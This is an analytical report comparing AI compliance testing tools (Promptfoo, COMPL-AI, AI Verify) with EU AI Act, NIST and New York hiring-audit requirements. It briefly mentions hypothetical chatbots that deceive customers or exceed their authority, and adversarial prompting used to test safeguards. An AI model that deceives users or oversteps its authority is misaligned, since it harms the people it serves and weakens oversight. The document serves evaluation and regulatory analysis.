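For social scoring, Promptfoo says the misinformation test checks for "false characterizations of individuals". But a social score can be accurate and still illegal. Suppose a city used accurate records of overdue library books to move families down the waiting list for housing. It would be penalising them in a setting unrelated to the one its data came from, which Article 5(c) forbids. According to the recitals that Prighter publishes with the article, the ban is meant to prevent discrimination and the exclusion of groups, and does not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. The overreliance plugin, which checks whether a chatbot accepts a user's false assumption, would also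 do little to detect this kind of scoring.

Promptfoo tests for manipulation partly with its hijacking plugin, which checks whether a person can divert an AI system from its job, whereas Articles 5(a) and 5(b) protect people from AI systems. Promptfoo also describes the relevant harm as physical or psychological, but the enacted text refers to "significant harm", and the recitals include damage to financial interests. A sales chatbot that deceived a confused pensioner into a ruinous loan could therefore fall under the law but outside Promptfoo's description. The misinformation plugin might still catch the deception if it involved a false statement.

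None of the employment plugins tests for bias. The European Commission gives discrimination as a main reason for treating hiring software as high-risk, and its first example is a tool that might rank candidates low, or exclude them, because of gender or disability. The Act also calls for providers of high-risk systems to detect and correct bias. It allows them to process sensitive personal data for that purpose under strict conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Promptfoo has bias plugins that would be an obvious, though partial, addition, but none of the 14 lists in the EU preset includes one.

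The critical-infrastructure list fits its subject best, because an injected command could disrupt a water supply and the Act requires high-risk systems to meet cybersecurity standards.

### What is missing from the list of bans

As enacted, Article 5 of the EU AI Act contained eight prohibitions, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Promptfoo lists six prohibited practices, five of which match the Act's. It omits crime prediction, face scraping and emotion inference. A company whose software guessed employees' moods from their voices could therefore run the whole Article 5 preset without testing for the practice most likely to get it fined.

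Sauter's *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance*, published on Promptfoo's own blog before the bans took effect in February 2025, listed two of the three, crime prediction and emotion inference, among the banned practices. It also suggested a custom test in which a chatbot fails if it gives the user a social score or infers whether someone is likely to commit a crime. That test is much closer to Article 5 than the preset's social-scoring tests are.

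The sixth practice on Promptfoo's list is "post" remote biometric identification, which means identifying people later from recorded footage. The Act treats this as a high-risk use and regulates it in a separate article, rather than banning it in Article 5. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police searching for a particular suspect must usually get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not use the technology in an untargeted way. A firm selling such software could conclude from the preset that its product was illegal, when in fact its customers need a judge's approval and good records to use it.

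An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Promptfoo's July list therefore covers five of the ten prohibited practices. Its timeline is also out of date. It puts the high-risk requirements 24 months after the Act came into force, which would have been August 2026, but the amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

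### What a chatbot's replies can show

Fixing the paraphrases, adding the missing bans and including bias plugins under employment would still leave a problem, because many of these clauses govern what a system is for or what an organisation does. A chatbot's replies are poor evidence of the system's purpose and almost no evidence of the organisation's conduct.

Most entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act begin with the words "AI systems intended to be used", and the rest also depend on use. Two products built on the same language model might both compare CVs with job adverts, one for an employer ranking applicants and the other for a jobseeker deciding where to apply. The European Commission classes the first as high-risk and puts the second outside the employment category, because the jobseeker controls it and is the only one who sees the results. The two products might give identical replies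 to identical prompts, so a regulator could not tell from a scan of the replies which one had to meet the high-risk requirements.

Osborne Clarke's text of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A compliance officer would learn more about that purpose from these documents than from running many test prompts.

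Promptfoo uses the same three plugins for biometric categorisation, live identification by police and the high-risk biometric uses in Annex III. The EU AI Act bans certain forms of categorisation, bans live police identification with exceptions, and permits the Annex III uses under strict conditions. The plugins look for leaks of personal data, so a clean result would not show which rules applied. Promptfoo tells users of the Annex III biometric tests to include in the application's stated purpose the behaviour they want to test. That should make the prompts more relevant, but the user has to supply the legal classification first.

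Duties on organisations are even harder to check from a transcript. According to the European Commission, employers who use a high-risk system at work must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, and must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Promptfoo describes its overreliance test for employment as a way to "ensure human oversight in decisions". The test can show that a chatbot corrects a mistaken user, but not whether anyone in the personnel department has the authority to overrule the software.

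Replies can still matter under the law. The ban on manipulation covers techniques with a harmful effect as well as a harmful objective, so a record of a chatbot deceiving customers could be important evidence. The new bans on sexual images depend even more directly on output. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a provider can break them unintentionally if its system makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. Repeated automated attempts to get past the safeguards would help to establish whether a system meets both conditions. These bans are among the clauses best suited to a scan, but the July preset has no tests for them.

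Sauter reasonably argues for going further because people can get a chatbot to behave in ways its makers never intended. A landlord might ask an ordinary office assistant to score tenants by their social media posts. A refusal would make the banned use harder, and a tester can count refusals. Counting refusals would measure a safeguard against social scoring by customers, but it wouldn't show whether the company that built the chatbot was running a scoring scheme of its own. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also says that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment.

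### Promptfoo's caveats

Promptfoo acknowledges some of these limits. It says three NIST subcategories need more than automated testing: environmental impact (2.12), stakeholder feedback (3.3) and business value (4.3). It advises users to document their tests, match test conditions to the setting of use, add manual review, and work on all four functions of the framework. For the Act, it lists documentation, transparency, human oversight, stop buttons, incident reporting and quality management as requirements beyond testing. Anyone who reads all this will understand that a scan covers only part of compliance.

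The labels are still misleading with these caveats. Promptfoo presents the organisational work as an addition to the clauses under test, but in many cases that work is what the clause requires. At least 11 of the 20 NIST subcategories with plugins concern how an organisation chooses, documents, checks or follows up its measurements. Promptfoo also assigns tests to 3.3 and 4.3, even though it says that 3.3 needs organisational procedures and 4.3 needs business context. A reader of the EU caveats wouldn't learn that the social-scoring tests don't look for social scoring, or that three bans are missing.

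Other statements on the same pages conflict with these caveats. Promptfoo says that the full preset "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria", but it does not test 1.3 or 2.12. Promptfoo also offers "complete" compliance testing for both documents. A manager who receives only the results may never see the caveats.

The best defence of the mapping is that it works as a useful index. If a chatbot exceeds its authority, the people who track risks under 3.1 should hear about it, and a label with that number could help the finding reach them. But the label should read "relevant to 3.1", and the pass or fail should apply only to the plugin. For clauses that no plugin covers, NIST already says in 1.1 that an organisation should document the risks it will not or cannot measure. Promptfoo leaves that sentence out of its paraphrase of 1.1 but follows it for 2.12, where it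 assigns no plugins and explains that assessing environmental impact requires monitoring the infrastructure. It could do the same for 3.3.

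## COMPL-AI and AI Verify: two public mappings from principles to tests

Promptfoo publishes its lists of tests with only brief reasons for them. COMPL-AI, from researchers in Switzerland and Bulgaria, and AI Verify, which Singapore's government began, come with fuller explanations. Software can't test some of the principles in these two mappings, so COMPL-AI has no test for one of its principles and AI Verify relies heavily on company documents.

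### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a free set of benchmarks for language models, on 16 October 2024 (INSAIT, 2024). Thomas Regnier of the European Commission welcomed it as "a first step" in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements, according to ID Tech. COMPL-AI has no official standing, and its makers warn against reading its results as legal findings.

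Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started from Recital 27, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. The recital lists seven ethical principles, but they used six because the Act mentions accountability without defining it. They collected the Act's requirements for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, restated them in terms AI researchers use, and sorted them under the principles. They then chose or built benchmarks for as many requirements as they could.

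| Principle | Technical requirements | Requirements with a benchmark | Range of scores across 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 0 | 0 | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | 3 | 2 | 0.40 to 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 3 | 3 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Transparency | 8 | 4 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 2 | 2 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

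COMPL-AI has 18 requirements. It has benchmarks for 12 of them, uses forms or summaries of other results for four, and has nothing for the remaining two.

The launch version of COMPL-AI had 27 benchmarks, and Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 of them on each of 12 models, all now old. Nine were open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and the three closed models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo highest. Small models were much less robust than large ones, and all 12 did well on the tests for toxic text.

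Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no model fully complied with the Act, more because companies disclosed too little about their training methods and data than because of the models' scores. They also say they can't judge compliance from a score until official standards exist.

COMPL-AI's finding that models struggle with fairness depends heavily on one unusual test. COMPL-AI averages two fairness benchmarks. In the first, a model guesses from personal details whether somebody earns above a certain amount, and loses marks if its answers or errors differ between men and women. The models scored between 0.68 and 1.00. In the second, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to a neutrally described user and then to one whose religion, age or other trait is stated. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two lists,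 so two lists with 10 films in common score 10/30, or 0.33. COMPL-AI then takes the worst result for each kind of trait, and no model scored above 0.41.

A different list of films usually matters less to someone than a biased judgement of their income, but the two tests count equally. The income test also ignores accuracy, so a model that put everybody in the same income bracket would score a perfect 1.00.

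### Two clauses traced to their scores

Article 50(2) of the Act converts well into a test. It requires providers to mark machine-generated text so that software can detect it, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. COMPL-AI checks for a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a system's choice of words. The benchmark uses 1,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit and measures how often a detector recognises the model's texts, how often it still recognises them after another program has paraphrased them, and how often it wrongly flags human writing.

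If the detector flags more than 1% of human texts, the score is zero, because false alarms could lead to innocent people being accused of plagiarism. Otherwise the score is the average of the two detection rates. A detector that caught 95% of the original texts and 65% of the paraphrased ones would score 0.80, but zero if it also flagged 2% of human texts.

These measurements correspond closely to "effective", "robust" and "reliable", but none covers "interoperable". All 12 models scored zero because none came with a watermark that the researchers could test. COMPL-AI's label for the requirement, "traceability", is too broad, because it could also cover how a system reached a decision or where its data came from, as it did for the Pentagon.

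Interpretability translates poorly into tests. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the people and organisations using them, to interpret their output. Guldimann and colleagues found that most methods for looking inside large language models did not scale well enough for realistic use, so they measured calibration instead, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one benchmark, the model answers trivia questions and then judges whether its answers are right. In the other, it picks film titles from descriptions in emoji, and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to its answers with how often they are right.

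The measure is the expected calibration error. The tester groups answers by confidence and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$, $a_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $c_b$ is their average confidence. If a model gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and got 70 right, its error would be 0.2. Smaller errors earn higher scores, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 for interpretability.

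Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan with 80% confidence, and 80% of such recommendations are right. The loan officer knows how far to trust the model, which is part of interpreting its output. But the officer can't tell whether the applicant's income or postcode led to the refusal, and good calibration on film titles may not carry over to loans. COMPL-AI measures calibration in place of the quality named in the law. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses much of the requirement, but they still report the results under the broad label.

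### What COMPL-AI left untested

Recital 27 calls for AI that humans can appropriately control and oversee. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that this principle concerns society and whole systems, and places no technical requirements on the underlying model. This conclusion follows partly from their decision to test models without the surrounding software.

Saying that human oversight has "no technical requirements", rather than that it is untested, overstates the case. A model's behaviour can affect human control, for example when an AI agent receives an instruction to stop. Guldimann and colleagues also quote a clause of Article 14 under which the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly. They classify that clause under transparency, so the trivia and emoji tests serve as tests of part of human oversight.

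Corrigibility and explainability are the two requirements with no benchmark, form or summary. The researchers found no adequate tool for explaining a language model's output and no rigorous way to measure how explainable it is. Models can explain their own answers, but these explanations are often unreliable.

COMPL-AI found no clear definition or benchmark for corrigibility, and noted that it depends on the rest of the system. The term comes from Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk. One factor is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, which depends largely on an organisation's appeals process. COMPL-AI applies the term to AI systems and models instead of outcomes, but this didn't produce a misleading score because the researchers didn't test corrigibility.

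Training-data suitability has benchmarks for toxicity and bias, but the researchers couldn't run them for any of the 12 models because they had no access to the training data.

### Whether a blank protects a principle

Because COMPL-AI left human oversight blank, companies have no COMPL-AI score to misquote as evidence of it. Promptfoo's EU preset makes that error possible by counting a test of whether a chatbot accepts a user's mistake as evidence of human oversight.

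The protection weakens once someone averages the results. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is the average of its scores on five principles. With a score for the sixth, human oversight, the average could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.87. A reader who sees only "0.84" under the name of the EU AI Act can't know that it excludes human oversight.

A missing test result can also change which model ranks higher. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.64 for transparency and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71. The researchers had no interpretability result for Claude, so its score averages three requirements, including the zero for watermarking, while GPT-4 Turbo's averages four. If Claude had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 for interpretability, its transparency score would have been 0.72.

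The privacy scores are even easier to misread. GPT-4 Turbo scored a perfect 1.00 for privacy and data governance, but that score covers only two of the three requirements, because the third, training-data suitability, had no result. To test privacy, the researchers gave each model people's names and checked whether it would complete their email addresses. To test copyright, they gave it openings from copyrighted books and checked whether it would continue them word for word. They didn't know whether the companies had trained their models on those names and books, and they describe the benchmarks as largely ineffective.

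Later accounts differ in how they treat the blank for human agency. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) keeps the entry "No Technical" beside human agency in its table of COMPL-AI's benchmarks. A news summary, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, describes an assessment of "five primary categories". The tool's current page, *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes the tool as structured to cover six principles. It defines human oversight as supervision by people but lists no benchmark under that name.

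Leaving a principle untested can also lead companies to neglect it. Guldimann and colleagues expect companies to start optimising their models for the qualities that matter for compliance. If a public score guides that work, companies have little reason to spend money on a principle that can't raise the score. Marking a principle as untested avoids giving false evidence about it, provided that the mark stays next to the score. Reporting "five of six principles, 11 of 18 requirements" beside GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 would help.

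### COMPL-AI's current version

The makers have rebuilt COMPL-AI on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. A developer can run the whole suite on a model with one command, or try five questions from a single benchmark. The makers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy and plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They warn that scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name.

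COMPL-AI's current page lists 27 benchmarks under nine requirements. A third of the benchmarks measure capabilities, including competition mathematics and programming. None covers privacy, copyright, training data or watermarking, so the benchmark that followed its clause most closely is no longer included, at least for now. The calibration tests remain under "interpretability". The developers describe the update as unfinished and say one of its aims is to cover more of the Act.

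They also advertise a public leaderboard. In the 2024 paper, Guldimann and colleagues said their main aim was to help companies assess their own models, not to rank models publicly. A leaderboard makes the summary score and the problems of averaging more prominent.

### How AI Verify divides its principles

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its data protection commission launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Authority, now runs it. According to the web version of the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the developers consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. The foundation extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025.

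The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles. For each one, it lists the desired outcomes, the steps a company should take, and the evidence needed to show that it took them. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable" to each check and can add an explanation. For four of the principles, some of the evidence comes from software tests.

| Principle | Software test for traditional AI | Software test for generative AI |
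|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Rank the inputs by their influence on predictions | None |
| Safety | None | Run benchmarks and adversarial prompts that might draw out harmful or false replies |
| Robustness | Compare accuracy before and after adding noise to the data | Compare results before and after changing prompts, for example with typing errors or synonyms |
| Fairness | Compare error rates between groups | Run benchmarks and adversarial prompts that might draw out harm to individuals or groups |

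AI Verify uses documented process checks for transparency, reproducibility, security, data governance, accountability and human oversight. The foundation's 2023 toolkit also used them for the eleventh principle, which covers inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being. Process checks and technical tests overlap somewhat, since some process checks call for records of technical tests that the company ran itself.

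According to its website, AI Verify has 106 checks, and 23 of them concern accountability and human oversight. COMPL-AI dropped accountability as a principle and found nothing to test under human oversight. AI Verify can cover both because it accepts evidence about the organisation.

"Fairness" means something different for each kind of AI. The software compares error rates between groups when it tests a traditional credit model, but checks for harmful replies, including toxic ones, when it tests a chatbot. If a bank replaced its credit model with a chatbot that advises on loans, its report could keep the word "fairness" even though the test had switched from wrong decisions to harmful language. The process checks would still call for bias monitoring, but the software test would be narrower unless the bank chose prompts that also test for unequal advice.

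### What a reader sees in the report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an imaginary company whose model predicts whether people will default on loans. The summary page shows "3 / 3" for tests successfully run and, for the process checks, 32 answers of "Yes", 29 of "No" and 24 of "Not applicable".

The 3/3 means only that the software finished running three tests, but a hurried reader could think the model passed them. A later page shows that the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 26% after the software alters the data, and includes a warning that the model may not be robust. The process results can also be summarized in different ways. The company has evidence for 38% of all 85 checks, or 52% if it leaves out those it considers inapplicable.

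The details show why both kinds of evidence are useful. In the explainability test, gender and race rank fourth and fifth among the eight inputs that influence the model. The fairness test compares results by gender only and finds small differences. A reader who saw only the fairness chart might conclude that the model is fair.

The process checks give reasons for doubt, because the company had not fully identified which personal characteristics to treat as sensitive and had no complete strategy for choosing a measure of fairness. One measure it chose was the false discovery rate, here the share of predicted defaulters who would in fact repay. The maker of COMPAS relied on equality of this kind, but that didn't answer the journalists' complaint. The framework also advises companies to consult affected communities, where feasible, on how to define fairness, and no error rate can show whether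 a company has done so.

### How strong process checks are

When a principle concerns organisations, process checks still assess the organisation. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches some of the foundation's accountability checks to the clauses on staff responsibilities and on reporting concerns in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

Most of the checks establish only that a document exists, though. One requires a manual on deactivating an AI model, but a company could have an excellent manual and a switch that doesn't work. An automated shutdown test would reveal the broken switch but not whether staff had read the manual, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

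A "Yes" also doesn't show how strong the supporting documents are as evidence. The foundation lists both policies that give staff the power to overrule an AI system and logs of the times they did, but only the logs show whether staff use that power. If a benefits office had a good policy but its log contained 4,000 recommendations and no reversals, an auditor would have reason to ask whether anyone was reviewing the recommendations.

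The strength of the evidence also depends on who fills in the form. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows either self-assessment or independent assessment. An outside auditor who reads the logs and interviews staff provides much stronger evidence than a company that assesses itself. Process checks are therefore better evidence of who is responsible for a system than a chatbot's replies are, but they are usually weaker evidence of how the system behaves.

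### Testing applications in use

The foundation offers Project Moonshot, a tool that tests applications built on language models using benchmarks and automated adversarial prompts. In February 2025, the foundation and its parent authority also began a pilot in which specialist firms tested other organisations' generative AI. The pilot involved more than 33 companies and led to 17 case studies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

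The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's ground rules, which differed from COMPL-AI's approach. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. They tested whole applications, not just the models inside them. The pilot excluded process compliance, so it provides no evidence on how well AI Verify's checklists work.

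According to TechNode Global, one of the pilot's main findings was that risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. The foundation gives the example of false statements, which are much less tolerable in a healthcare application than in an internal helpdesk. A model with a single COMPL-AI score could therefore be acceptable in the helpdesk but not in the hospital. Testers found it hard to narrow the risks down to specific tests, and the recommendation was to involve subject experts throughout an application's life. A nurse, for example, may know which wrong answer about a drug's dose would be dangerous when a general benchmark might not include that drug.

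After the pilot, the authority consulted on a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covered four risks at that stage: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. These risks are narrower than "safety" or "accountability" and much closer to what testers can observe.

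## New York City's bias audit for hiring software

The EU AI Act does not supply a measure of fairness, so COMPL-AI's researchers had to choose their own, but New York City wrote a formula into its rules. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to combat discrimination in hiring, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to publish bias audits of commercial software.

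### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

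The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers only tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking. It also applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

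Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a work sample. The second gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. Only the first bank needs an audit. Each bank also decides for itself which description fits its hiring process.

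### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and then calculates

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 100 men and 80 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, so a woman who applies is three-quarters as likely as a man to move forward.

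When a tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor has to compare these shares across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. DCWP illustrates this with an imaginary employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Comparison | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
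| Sex | Men, 54.3% | Women, 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic or Latino, 64.2% | White, 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Both together | Hispanic or Latino men, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, 75% | Asian women, 25% | 0.33 |

A comparison by sex alone would have hidden the result for Asian women. But there were only 12, and ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's size and rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

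### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio compares how often groups advance, and none of the required calculations measures whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for any large group. A program that accepted the least qualified women and rejected the best would too, as long as it accepted enough of them. The employer in DCWP's example never has to show that "culture fit" matters for the job. The ratio also doesn't show the cause of a gap, which might be biased software or differences in the applicants' experience.

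For tools that give scores, using the median can also hide disparities among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

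The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy, which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. According to Wright and colleagues, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias in 2023, over software that rejected all older applicants. New York's formula would not have detected that bias.

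The audit therefore narrows the law's aim. Unequal selection rates are evidence of discrimination, but only of one kind and against only some of the people at risk.

### The missing pass mark

The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers don't have to take any specific action based on the results. Local Law 144 would let an employer publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

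Many readers use the four-fifths rule as a pass mark instead. Under this US guideline, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Agencies would therefore generally suspect adverse impact at a ratio of 0.75 but not at 0.82. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that people who build fairness software have mistaken this rule for the law. Disparate impact is the US legal term for unintentional discrimination, where a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A plaintiff has to choose a suitable population for comparison, find a statistical disparity and link it to the practice. The choice of population can be contentious. For example, to decide whether women are under-represented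 among Brooklyn's firefighters, one could compare the firefighters with the residents of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business, and both sides may argue over less discriminatory alternatives. The paper concludes that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and the two can give different results. In the example where 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women were selected, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 16% of the time even if both groups had the same prospects. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, that probability falls to roughly 1 in 100,000, but the ratio is still 0.75. A tool that selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women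 would satisfy the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.84, although a gap that large would be extremely unlikely to appear by chance.

New York avoided part of this mistake by not setting a threshold, but some companies have still drawn firm conclusions from the audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed", even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

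### The case for a fixed formula

A fixed formula still has advantages. Anyone with the counts can recalculate an impact ratio, and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, whereas Promptfoo's probes and grading rules can change between scans. An employer also can't switch to a more flattering definition of fairness, unlike the two sides in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the formula openly, after publishing two drafts and holding two hearings where employers, vendors and advocacy groups could object.

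The calculations are also easy to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the audit company Eticas built to do this.

Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. Outsiders could spot the problem because the formula was public.

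But the formula doesn't determine what data auditors use. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, so an audit may contain little information about the employer that publishes it. When there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which tends to produce a good ratio regardless of how the real tool behaves.

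Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, where all of those applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was still 28% when they assumed that those applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

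### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The employers were largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

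The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that they gave the output too little weight to be covered. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

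This discretion probably also affected which results became public. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer under federal law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Withholding bad results would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that employers withheld them.

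Gerchick and colleagues later reported at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This seems much worse than the result from Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that covers every group in DCWP's first example contains 23 ratios. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one. The two samples also cover different periods, so the figures do not show that the tools became more biased.

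Wright and colleagues still see some value in the law, because it makes employers measure results and discuss whether they need these tools. One employer in their survey had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also pulled back from using them, even without enforcement. No one knows whether this reduced discrimination, because the people who replaced the software may also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

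### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

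Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers already knew had published audits. The check therefore couldn't have caught an employer that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because many complaints may never have reached DCWP and it had checked few companies. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

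Enforcement may have become more likely in 2026. DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More enforcement could make more audits public, though it wouldn't add a pass mark or extend the formula to age and disability. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

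## The US government's neutrality rule for language models

A company that breaks the federal government's rule on politically neutral AI can lose a contract, but the government has published no standard test for detecting a breach. New York City's law, by contrast, provides a formula but attaches no penalty to a bad result.

The rule began with Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", set out in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025):

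- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
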